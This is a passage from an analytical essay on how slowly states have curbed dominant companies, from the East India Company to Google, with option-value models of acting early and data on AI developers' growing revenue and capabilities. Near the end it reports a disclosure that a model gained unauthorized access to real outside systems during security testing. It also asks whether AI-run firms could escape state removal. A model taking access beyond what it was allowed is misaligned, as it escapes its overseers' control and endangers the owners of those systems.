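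The Métis could object more forcefully. Their leader in 1869 was Louis Riel, whose father had helped organize the protest at Sayer's trial. Riel said a company of strangers "had the audacity to attempt to sell the people of the soil". He wanted Canada to negotiate with the people of Red River instead. Canada had planned to take over on December 1, 1869, but an uprising and Riel's provisional government delayed the transfer until July 15, 1870. By then Canada had negotiated terms with the provisional government and agreed to create the province of Manitoba. The law that created the province also protected everything the company had obtained in the deed.

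Canada gave the Métis *scrip*, certificates for land or money, and speculators soon acquired much of it. It made treaties with First Nations that provided reserves, some hunting and fishing rights, and annual payments of about five dollars a person. At treaty talks in 1874, a man called The Gambler told the government's negotiators that the company had "stolen our land". Indigenous negotiators also asked for the £300,000 that Canada had paid the company.

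By 1930 the government had set aside 559,301 acres in Manitoba for First Nations and granted 1,279,965 acres to the company. These figures exclude the treaties' other benefits, but also the company's valuable town lots in places such as Winnipeg. Tough reasonably concludes that the outcome was not equitable.

### The case for patience

Britain had some good reasons to wait. Rupert's Land had few settlers and brought the Crown little revenue, and a new colony there would have been expensive to run. Canada's own representative in 1857, Chief Justice William Draper, thought Canada could not govern the region well until it had better routes there. No railway fully connected the prairies to eastern Canada until 1885.

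The 1857 committee also argued that the monopoly protected animals and people. It predicted that open competition would wipe out the more valuable fur-bearing animals within a few years and bring in much more alcohol, with "fatal effects" on the Indigenous population. The argument about animals is plausible, because a company that expects to be the only buyer for decades has a reason to leave enough animals to breed. But the committee was forecasting, and it had heard a good deal of evidence from people connected with the company. According to a catalog note to UK Parliament's *Minutes of Evidence, Select Committee of the Hudson's Bay Company (13)*, members deferred to company officials about the region's Indigenous residents.

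Even if the forecast was right, it was a better argument for limiting trapping and alcohol than for letting a company own and govern the territory. It also did not require keeping trappers out of the negotiations over their land.

But acting sooner would not necessarily have helped Indigenous people. The company wanted furs, so for most of its history it had little reason to interfere with how they used the land, whereas Canada wanted the land for farms. A transfer on similar terms in 1857 would have ended the monopoly 13 years earlier, but Indigenous people would probably have lost their land sooner too. The company had also accepted some social obligations to the people it traded with. After 1870 it cut back on these, arguing that they were now the government's responsibility.

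## Fast responses and what four slow cases can prove

The four companies kept their power for between 32 and 93 years after it was evident.

| Company | Dominance evident | First binding measure | Effective response | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 1765 | Regulating Act, 1773 (8 years) | Crown rule, 1858 (93 years) | The uprising of 1857 |
| Hudson's Bay Company | 1821 | License expires, 1859 (38 years) | Transfer to Canada, 1870 (49 years) | Granville's take-it-or-leave-it terms of 1869 |
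| Standard Oil | 1879 | Ohio judgment, 1892 (13 years) | Breakup order, 1911 (32 years) | The federal suit of 1906 |
| Bell System | 1913 | Oregon decree, 1914 (8 months) | Breakup, 1984 (70 years) | The federal suit of 1974 |

For Standard Oil, the table uses the first order addressed to the company itself, which gives 13 years. Counting the Sherman Act instead would give 11. The Hudson's Bay entry is generous to Britain because it counts letting a license run out as a response.

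The average lag is about 15 years to the first binding measure and 61 years to the effective response. The first lag was a poor predictor of the second. Bell faced a binding order sooner than the other three monopolies but had the second longest lag to an effective response.

The 61-year figure does not show how long a state normally needs to respond, because of how these companies were chosen.

### Companies that nobody stopped in time

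If Parliament had taken over Bengal's taxes in 1767, as Chatham wanted, the East India Company would have been a trading firm that briefly held a province, and few people would study it now. A government that acts early usually leaves nothing memorable behind. A list of famous monopolies therefore consists mostly of slow responses, however quickly governments usually act, and we can't tell from it whether slow responses are typical.

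Some of the missing cases are companies that never became monopolies. Since 1976, American companies have had to notify the government before they complete a large merger. When officials block a merger at that stage, it creates no dominant company, so there is no lag to measure.

The list also has a bias that makes states look faster, because all four lags have an end date, which excludes any company that still has its power. On balance, the four cases probably make states look slower than they usually are, but nobody can say by how much.

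A better sample would start from every case, whether or not the company became famous. *A Statistical Study of Antitrust Enforcement* (Posner, 1970) did this for American antitrust suits. *Department of Justice Antitrust Enforcement, 1955-1997* (Dau-Schmidt, Gallo and colleagues, 2000) updated that work using a publisher's register that summarizes every Justice Department antitrust case in order of filing.

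Kovacic (1989), in *Failed Expectations*, built on Posner's counts and found that the federal government had brought 145 monopolization suits since 1890, 136 of them against single companies. Only 34 of the 145 ended in substantial *divestiture*, in which the company had to give up a large part of its business. That number depends on what counts as substantial. Posner found 32 such cases in 1970 but 24 in a 1976 book, apparently because he used a stricter test.

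*Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall and Elzinga, 2002) lists 423 cases that the government won or settled, so it must use a broader definition of monopolization. Of the 336 civil cases, 95 (28 percent) led to a structural remedy. On either count, roughly a quarter of the cases changed a company's structure, so Standard Oil and Bell are unusual both in how their cases ended and in how long the government waited. Even a complete list of lawsuits leaves out the companies that the government never sued.

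Four hand-picked cases can still refute the idea that a competent government, once it knows about a company's power, will always deal with it promptly, and one well-documented case would be enough. Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth were among the most capable states in the world. Their officials had the facts and often the legal means to act, but they still took decades.

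The four cases are weaker evidence about what causes delay. Ministers depended on the East India Company's money, for example, but perhaps governments that act quickly depend on companies' money too. Testing this would require comparing a slow case with a fast one, preferably in the same country and under the same law.

### Northern Securities

On November 13, 1901, the banker J. P. Morgan and the railroad owner James J. Hill announced the Northern Securities Company, a holding company for the shares of two competing railroads, the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific. Its dominance was evident from its first day. The blog dwkcommentaries describes it as the second largest company in the world, with annual revenues of $100 million, and a New York newspaper saw it as another step toward universal monopoly.

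Minnesota acted before the federal government. In *Minnesota v. Northern Securities Co* (1902), its attorney general asked the Supreme Court for permission to sue the company there. The justices heard the request in January and turned it down. President Theodore Roosevelt's administration announced its own suit on February 19 and filed it in March, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules Against Northern Securities*.

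The company's lawyers argued that it had done nothing to restrain trade and that its founders had meant to develop trade. The lower court ruled against the company on April 9, 1903, holding that the merger had "destroyed every motive for competition" between the two lines (quoted in USGenNet's *The Northern Securities and Standard Oil Decisions*). The Supreme Court upheld the dissolution by five votes to four on March 14, 1904, in *Northern Securities Company v. United States*.

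The response took 28 months, 4 before the suit and 24 in the courts. The response to Standard Oil took 32 years, 27 before the suit and 5 in the courts. The same president brought both suits under the Sherman Act.

In February 1903, while the Northern Securities railroad case was pending, Congress passed the Expediting Act to speed up antitrust suits. It let the attorney general certify a suit as one of general public importance. The lower court then had to give the suit priority and hear it with at least three judges, and any appeal went straight to the Supreme Court. But the Standard Oil suit also benefited from this law, so the law can't explain why that suit took more than twice as long. It probably took longer because the government had to prove more than thirty years of conduct, much of it secret, whereas in Northern Securities it had to prove one recent exchange of shares that the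 owners had announced themselves.

The larger difference, before the suit, had more to do with the government's search for a test case. Since the *Knight* decision of 1895, lawyers had advised businessmen that the Sherman Act forbade cartels but tolerated mergers. According to Kovacic, this advice helped set off the merger wave that followed. A railroad merger was a good way to challenge that advice, because *Knight* had excluded manufacturing from the Act, but trains running from Minnesota to the Pacific were clearly interstate commerce. In the *Oral Argument of the Attorney-General for the United States* (1903), Philander Knox told the justices that the government had brought the suit to settle a question as well as to stop a violation. The Court's answer, together with a stock market crash in 1903, ended the merger wave.

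It is less clear how much the dissolution changed for shippers. Northern Securities distributed the railroads' shares to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so Hill and Morgan's group kept large stakes in both lines. The 28-month figure is a fair measure of how fast the government could bind the company and undo the merger, but it may be too short under a strict definition of effective response.

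### A law and someone willing to use it

Roosevelt could sue within four months because the Sherman Act already existed. Without it, his administration would first have needed a new statute, and Congress had taken 11 years to pass the Sherman Act. An existing legal power shortens a state's response by at least the time it takes to create that power.

It guarantees little else, because officials may not want to use it. Attorney General Richard Olney wrote after losing *Knight* that he had taken responsibility for "not prosecuting under a law I believe to be no good".

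Kovacic finds that most American monopolization suits fall into three periods, 1904 to 1920, 1937 to 1956, and 1969 to 1982. Each followed years in which officials had tolerated mergers and dominant companies. A scandal or an economic crisis then turned the public against big business, and economists and lawyers had arguments ready for breaking companies up. Each period includes one of the three federal suits against Bell, filed in 1913, 1949 and 1974. So how long a company goes without being sued may depend more on when in this cycle it acts than on what it does. A firm that became dominant in 1921, for example, could expect to wait about 16 years for the next period of frequent suits.

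Kovacic expected a fourth and probably limited round of suits by the end of the century, though many antitrust lawyers at the time thought such suits were finished. The government sued Microsoft in 1998.

### How long the courts take

Marx (1975), in *Economic Theory and Judicial Process*, puts the average dissolution proceeding in a monopolization case at eight years. Kovacic writes that monopolization suits often take eight to ten years.

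These figures count from when the government sues, so they measure only the implementation lag. By that measure, the famous cases took an ordinary amount of time. The suit that broke up Standard Oil took about five years and the one that broke up Bell took about nine, a small part of the total lag in each case.

Court delay is a more serious problem for cases brought promptly, because it then makes up most of the lag. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolizing the computer business and dropped the case 13 years later, under the fifth president and ninth attorney general to oversee it. By then the trial had lasted 700 days and the transcript ran to more than 104,000 pages. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Exxon and seven other oil companies spent eight years in pretrial proceedings. When the commission dismissed it in 1981, both sides agreed that they needed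 several more years just to finish exchanging evidence.

Kovacic's explanation is partly about career incentives. An official who opens a big case gets credit immediately, but the benefits of hiring good staff and studying an industry come after that official has left. In 1989, a new government antitrust lawyer earned $30,000 to $45,000 a year less than one at a private firm, and many left once they had enough experience to get hired by one. These incentives made agencies better at starting suits than at finishing them.

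Easterbrook (1981), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, argues more radically that industries change faster than courts can act, so judges should give up on breakups and limit themselves to damages and orders against specific practices. His best example is the aluminum producer Alcoa, whose market share fell from 90 percent to about 45 percent while the government's case against it ran from 1937 to 1951. The computer industry went through two generations of machines during the case against IBM.

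Government action accounted for some of this. Alcoa's share fell partly because the government had built aluminum plants during the Second World War and afterward sold them to two new competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser. Easterbrook also counted Bell among the cases that technology had overtaken, but the breakup still opened Bell's equipment purchases to competitors, so technology had evidently not made court action unnecessary.

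Easterbrook's claim that concentration disappears from markets sooner than antitrust cases disappear from courts also has a selection problem. Dominance faded in the cases of Alcoa and IBM but lasted for decades in those of Standard Oil and Bell. A government needs to know which kind of company it is facing, and neither pair of cases helps much with that.

### The Google search case

A current case tests whether governments have become faster. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 for monopolizing internet search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained its monopoly illegally, largely by paying Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine on their devices. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts of this kind and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He let it keep its Chrome browser and go on paying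 for default placement.

That is almost five years from the suit to the first remedy. The Northern Securities case took two years from suit to final judgment under the same statute.

Both sides appealed. Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states that joined the suit want the court to ban the payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports their argument that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

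Meanwhile, the parties are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the remedies Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The Justice Department and Google agreed to ask the appeals court to hear them as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). A further appeal to the Supreme Court is possible, so the case could easily reach the eight-year average.

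As with Standard Oil, the suit accounts for only the last part of the lag. The Federal Trade Commission had already investigated Google's search business and closed the inquiry in January 2013 without suing. Counted from then, the lag is nearly 14 years so far.

The industry changed during this case too. ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued, and Mehta cited the rise of AI chatbots as one reason for a cautious remedy. He may have been right that chatbots would compete with Google. But a company gains from this kind of caution whenever its case runs long enough for a new technology to appear.

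In a separate case about Google's advertising tools, Judge Leonie Brinkema also found illegal monopolies but declined, in September 2026, to break up the company. The Department of Justice (2026) announced that it had won "substantial relief", including an order that Google's products work closely with those of its rivals. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) criticizes both judges for leaving Google with the means it had used to exclude competitors. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, but the department isn't a neutral judge of the outcome either. Whether the orders are effective responses or partial measures depends on whether rivals gain users over the next few years.

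The two agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. Judges have long been reluctant to order breakups. In 1916 one found that the American Can Company had broken the law but refused to dissolve it, saying he was "frankly reluctant to destroy so finely adjusted an industrial machine" (quoted in Kovacic).

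### Ant Group

China has shown how fast a state can move when it doesn't have to persuade a judge. In a public speech in October 2020, Jack Ma, a co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, accused the country's financial regulators of a "pawnshop mentality". Ma also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company about to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $310 billion, in what would have been the largest flotation in history. In early November, days after the speech and two days before trading was due to start, the authorities stopped the sale. Dalrymple's essay in DT Next recounts that regulators then fined Alibaba $2.75 billion and forced Ant to restructure, that the government began campaigns against whole sectors of the economy, and that Ma largely disappeared from public life until February 2025.

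The few days are counted from Ma's speech. The response was slower if it is counted, like the other cases, from when Ant's power was evident. Ant's payment app had for years been one of the two that dominated mobile payments in China, and the state had let it grow. China had a long recognition or decision lag, or a long period of forbearance, and then almost no implementation lag.

Dalrymple presents the episode, along with the end of the East India Company, as proof that states can master corporations. The episode does prove that a determined executive branch can stop one of the world's most valuable companies within days. Regulators had a respectable reason to act, since Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks supplied most of the money and bore most of the risk. But they had presumably known that before Ma spoke. Because no court heard the evidence before the flotation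 stopped, outsiders cannot tell how far the state was responding to risky lending, to private power or to an insult.

That uncertainty is a large part of the harm when a state acts quickly by bypassing due process. Northern Securities lost in 28 months, but it knew the charge and answered it, and four of the nine justices publicly sided with it. Other companies could read the opinions and work out which mergers were still legal. A Chinese founder who saw what happened to Ant in November 2020 could reasonably have concluded that the thing to avoid was criticizing regulators.

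## Irreversibility and the choice between acting and waiting

China's regulators could stop Ant Group within days because it needed their approval to sell shares to the public. A government can move just as fast and still fail if the company no longer needs anything from it. How long a state can safely take to respond therefore depends on whether it could still undo the company's power later, and how hard that would be.

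### Three senses of irreversible

Strictly, a shift of power is irreversible only if no later state action could undo it without losses greater than anyone would or could bear. This is *permanent power*. People also use "irreversible" for *ruinous removal*, where the state can still take the power away, but only through something like a war or the collapse of a service everyone needs, and for *lasting harm*, where the state takes the power away but cannot repair the harm the company did with it.

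The East India Company, the Hudson's Bay Company, Standard Oil and Bell all eventually lost the power that had troubled the state. Removing that power came closest to being ruinous in India. The act of 1858 was easy to pass, but Parliament passed it only after the uprising of 1857. Harm that outlasted the companies' power was more common. Britain went on exploiting India after the company had gone, First Nations did not get the prairies back, and the breakup of Standard Oil did not undo the mergers in other industries that had copied its trust.

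A list of lags that ended cannot show that permanent power is impossible, because it leaves out any company that kept its power for good. If a trading company had seized a territory and never lost it, people would probably now call it a government and not think to include it in the list.

All four companies also still needed things that states controlled. The East India Company needed its charter, government loans and the Royal Navy. Standard Oil's owners held their wealth in shares, which have value only while courts enforce them. The Hudson's Bay Company could not enforce its monopoly at Red River after Britain withdrew its troops. A company whose AI systems did the work of its staff, lawyers and guards might need much less from states, and Standard Oil's history does not show whether a state could still remove such a company.

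### Early ignorance and late control

A government that worries about private power becoming permanent has a reason to act early, but that is when it knows least. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, described this problem in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. A government could easily change a new technology's course but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

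Both halves of the dilemma have the same cause. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the effects of a new technology become evident only as people build it into products, use it widely and make it part of social and economic life. By then they depend on it. For example, a town may discover the effects of cars only after it has built suburbs that nobody can reach by train.

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) applies the dilemma to governments facing AI. Regulating too little may expose their citizens to risk, while regulating too much may hold back innovation or drive it abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly.

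Collingridge's dilemma explains little of the delay in the four historical cases. Officials recognized the power of the East India Company and Bell early, and most of the delay came afterward. It is easier to see that a company refines nine tenths of a country's oil than to foresee what a new technology will do. Governments have to do both with AI developers, because a developer's power depends on what its models will soon be able to do.

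Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and fix at little expense, since he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. He also advised keeping several technical options available, because a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his arguments in depth.

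### The value of keeping options open

Arrow and Fisher's 1974 economics paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explains why it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open, using the example of land that a developer could not restore afterward. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose a dam would be worth 10 if a planner built it now and 9 if she built it in ten years. The valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 18 or nothing if left alone, and in ten years everyone will know which. Waiting is worth 13.5 on average, because she can build the dam if the valley proves worthless, gaining 9, and keep the valley if it proves valuable, gaining 18. Building now is worth 10, which is better only if she has to choose today between the dam and preserving the valley permanently, since the valley is worth 9 on average.

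If she waited and learned nothing, she could expect 9, so the information adds 4.5. Economists call this the *quasi-option value* of leaving the valley alone. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such development to some extent. Later work found the result less general when the question is how much to develop rather than whether to develop.

The 4.5 depends entirely on the planner learning something by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delaying gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty. In that case the planner should build now and take the 10.

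Option value favors waiting to build the dam because nobody can undo its construction. It favors acting against pollution that may kill a lake for good, because a government can later lift a ban on the pollution but can't bring back the lake. People who cite option value to argue for waiting or for acting have usually already decided which mistake would be permanent.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* treats regulation itself as the step that is hard to reverse. It compares passing a rule to making a business investment that has an uncertain payoff, can be postponed, and can't be fully recovered. By that reasoning, a government should often wait to learn more before it regulates.

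Economists have studied the same question quantitatively in climate policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth extra cost if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. The studies it cites find that, with realistic figures, the danger of irreversible damage usually outweighs the value of waiting to learn more, which supports taxing carbon soon. For private power, the equivalent speeds are how fast a state learns whether a company is dangerous and how fast the company escapes the state's control.

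### A worked example

Suppose a state can act against a company now at a cost of 20, and the company will prove harmful with probability 0.3. If the state waits, it learns whether the company is harmful, but a harmful company does damage of 10 in the meantime. The state then acts against a harmful company, again at a cost of 20, unless it is too late. That happens with probability *q*, in which case the state loses 100 in total, including the interim damage.

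Waiting costs nothing if the company is harmless. If the company is harmful, waiting costs 30 when the state is still in time and 100 when it isn't. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

0.3 × [30 × (1 − *q*) + 100 × *q*] = 9 + 21*q*

If the state can always act later, *q* is zero and the expected loss from waiting is 9, less than half the loss of 20 from acting now. Waiting remains better until *q* reaches about 0.52, where 9 + 21*q* equals 20. In this example, a state should be willing to wait even if it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will be unable to act later against a harmful company.

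The advantage of waiting is that the state saves the 20 in the seven cases in ten where the company is harmless, an average saving of 14. Waiting is worthwhile only if the state learns something in the meantime. If it learned nothing and then acted anyway, it would lose that saving and face an expected cost of 23 + 21*q*, which is worse than acting now whatever *q* is.

If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss from waiting is 9 + 291*q*, and the threshold falls to about 0.04. The interim damage of 10 is lasting harm, since the state never gets it back. The loss of 100 might stand for a company that is ruinous to remove, and the loss of 1,000 for one that nobody can ever remove. A delay that is sensible in the first case can therefore be reckless in the second.

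Four historical cases can't show whether *q* is above or below 0.04. If every company of this kind had a 4 percent chance of becoming impossible to remove, all four companies in a random sample would still have lost their power about 85 percent of the time. The four cases here were not chosen at random, so they are even weaker evidence about *q*.

The calculation is also easy to abuse, because anyone can make the threshold as low as they like by imagining a larger loss. At a loss of one million, the threshold is about 1 in 27,000, and a government that reasoned this way would have to act against practically any company that someone could tell a frightening story about. Someone who wants early action therefore has to give a reason to think that *q* is more than negligible, such as a specific way for the company to escape state control, and not just that the loss would be huge.

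### When early action is hard to undo

The example treats acting now as a single payment of 20 that ends the state's problem. Critics of early regulation object that acting can be irreversible too. A bad rule may stay in force for decades, and a rule that only large companies can afford to follow may protect them from smaller competitors.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity notes that governments rarely repeal regulations. Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024, is an exception. In May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement that dropped several of its main requirements (Morrison Foerster, 2026). This is weak evidence that AI rules are easy to repeal, because no company had yet had to operate under the law. A rule becomes harder to remove once some companies have paid to comply with it and want newcomers to have to pay too.

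The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is a better test of whether regulation entrenches large companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for EU residents. An earlier working paper by the same researchers, using the same data, reports that concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 percent, partly because suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share.

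By the end of 2018 the overall increase in concentration had disappeared, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, the category regulators had watched most closely. The critics are right that a rule meant to restrain companies can help the biggest of them, though in this case most of the effect lasted months rather than decades.

In the worked example, acting costs more if unneeded rules persist. Suppose half of all unneeded rules stay in force, and each one that stays costs another 20. The company is harmless with probability 0.7, so the expected cost of acting now rises by 0.7 × 0.5 × 20 = 7, from 20 to 27.

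Early action may also fail. The first binding measure against each of the four historical companies left it with most of its power. Suppose an early measure fails half the time, and failure leaves the state where it would have been if it had waited. The expected loss from acting now is then 20 plus half the loss from waiting, so acting now is better only if the loss from waiting is more than 40.

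| Assumption about acting now | Act if *q* exceeds (loss of 100) | Act if *q* exceeds (loss of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 20 and always works | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Half of unneeded rules persist, at a further cost of 20 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Half of early measures fail | Never: waiting costs at most 30 | 0.11 |

If the worst loss is moderate, the chance that early measures fail is enough on its own to make waiting the better choice. The objections to acting early matter much less when the worst loss is enormous, because they only raise the threshold from 4 percent to 6 or 11 percent. People who agree about how badly regulation tends to work may therefore still disagree about whether to regulate AI early, because they disagree about how much there is to lose.

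A legislature could make an early rule easier to undo by giving it an expiry date, as Parliament did with the East India Company's trade monopoly. But an expiry date helps whoever wants the measure to lapse, which in 1813 meant the company's opponents. An expiry date on a rule restricting a company would help that company, which by then may be much better at blocking a renewal.

### Acting by degrees

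A state can also act partly now and partly later. How well this works depends on how the state learns about harms. If regulators discover them mainly by watching people use a technology, slowing its use also delays the evidence. This is a reason to let the technology spread faster, particularly if regulators can withdraw it later.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology whose risks society learns about over time. They find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

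*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. It assumes that nobody can scale a technology back down once a company has scaled it up. It also assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and may gain more than society if things go well, or suffer less if they go badly, so the company is tempted to scale up too fast.

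Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the project itself, using only what it knows, and updates it as new evidence arrives. A company may go slower than the cap because it values being able to stop if bad news comes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society then does at least as well as it would have under the regulator's own plan. Among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, this cap is the only one that the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

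That last property would be useful, because governments often fail to follow through, as Parliament did after its 1784 ban on conquest in India. But although the model allows for irreversible technology, it assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap in every period, however large the company has become. If the company's growth weakens the regulator, the cap would have to stop the company before it grew large enough to ignore the cap, and regulators may not know what size that is.

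Slower growth also allows time to build institutions and find technical fixes, an effect that Koh and Sanguanmoo include in an extension of their model. In the worked example, this is like paying to lower *q*. Suppose the loss is 100 and *q* is 0.5, so that waiting costs 19.5, barely less than acting. If the state could lower *q* to 0.2 by spending 3, perhaps on keeping a second supplier in business, its total expected cost would be 16.2. It would still have to act if the company proved harmful, but it would be much more likely to act in time.

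## How fast the power of AI developers is growing

How long a state can safely wait to respond to a company depends partly on how fast the company's power grows. An AI developer's models may become more capable, and the developer itself may gain money, influence over governments, and customers who cannot do without it. These two kinds of growth are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other. A developer that gives away an excellent model gains little power over the people who download it. The Bell System kept its power over American callers for decades with ordinary telephones.

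### The companies' own power

Outsiders used to know the finances of frontier AI developers mostly from leaks. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The accounts show revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended filing added third-quarter results (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI is still private, so the figures in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) come from an unnamed person familiar with them.

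| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $3.5 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $7 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |

The two earlier OpenAI figures follow from the growth rates in the same report. The companies count revenue differently, so it is safer to compare each company's revenue with its own past revenue than with the other's.

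Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year. Its growth from one quarter to the next slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent, but even 47 percent a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. OpenAI's revenue may have stopped growing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports the same annualized revenue at the end of November as at the end of September.

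Investors also valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time in May 2026, when a funding round put it at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale, which CBS News calls the largest in history. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies that the company is worth roughly $1.7 trillion. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off its own listing until 2027.

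Cash is a better guide to what a company can do next year. At the end of September, before the share sale, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. It was not yet reliably profitable. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss was mainly due to buying computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

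Outside shareholders will have little say in how Anthropic uses its money. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company run by the seven co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake, elects most of the directors. Nolan describes power at Anthropic as firmly in the co-founders' hands, which fits the shareholder votes better than the board. Whether the co-founders or the trust have more control, governments can't rely on outside investors to restrain the company.

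Anthropic also depends on others more than Standard Oil did. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half its revenue passes through online marketplaces run by its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Standard Oil, by contrast, controlled much of the pipeline network that its rivals needed.

Unlike the chartered companies, no AI developer governs a territory. Developers write rules for their customers and cut off those who break them, but their enforcement is incomplete. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its policies.

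### What the models can do

The models' capability has grown at least as fast as the companies' revenue. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents match or beat a professional's work on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

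That change took 13 months, while even the quick case against Northern Securities took 24 months from suit to final judgment. A score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean that AI can replace 41 percent of freelancers, because a client who has to check every result to find the good ones may still prefer to hire a person. But a client who found AI useless for this work in 2025 would have to reconsider.

A second measure comes from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for its base models, tested on its own computer code. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling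 laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power used to train it, would suggest a slowdown. The data cover only one developer, and nobody can directly calculate from a fall in loss how much more useful work a model can do. Still, both measures indicate that progress in 2026 was fast, and the loss data suggest that it was speeding up.

Computing power limits how good AI models can be and how many customers they can serve. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips are better suited to it. Counting all chips sold to date, Epoch AI estimated in November that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and expected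 the pace to slow.

These totals show that the number of agents at work can multiply within a year even if no model improves. Because they cover the whole world, they don't indicate whether any one developer is pulling ahead.

A developer does not always control what its models can do. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that a model had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing. Such an ability makes a model more dangerous without making the company more powerful, and a state that tracked only revenue and market share would miss it.

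### Why the power might concentrate

The usual argument that AI will end in monopoly starts with the cost of training. In April 2026 the *Minnesota Law Review* published a careful statement of that argument by two scholars who reject it, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. A *natural monopoly* is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, then:

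*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Goldstein and Salib are answering, argue that AI models cost a lot to train and little to run, so one company can serve the market for less than two could. If training a model costs $1 billion and each answer costs a cent, two companies that each serve half the customers spend $2 billion on training, while one company could give the same answers after spending $1 billion. Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that a popular product collects more data from its users, which improves the model and attracts more users. On this view, a government that waits to act will face a richer company.

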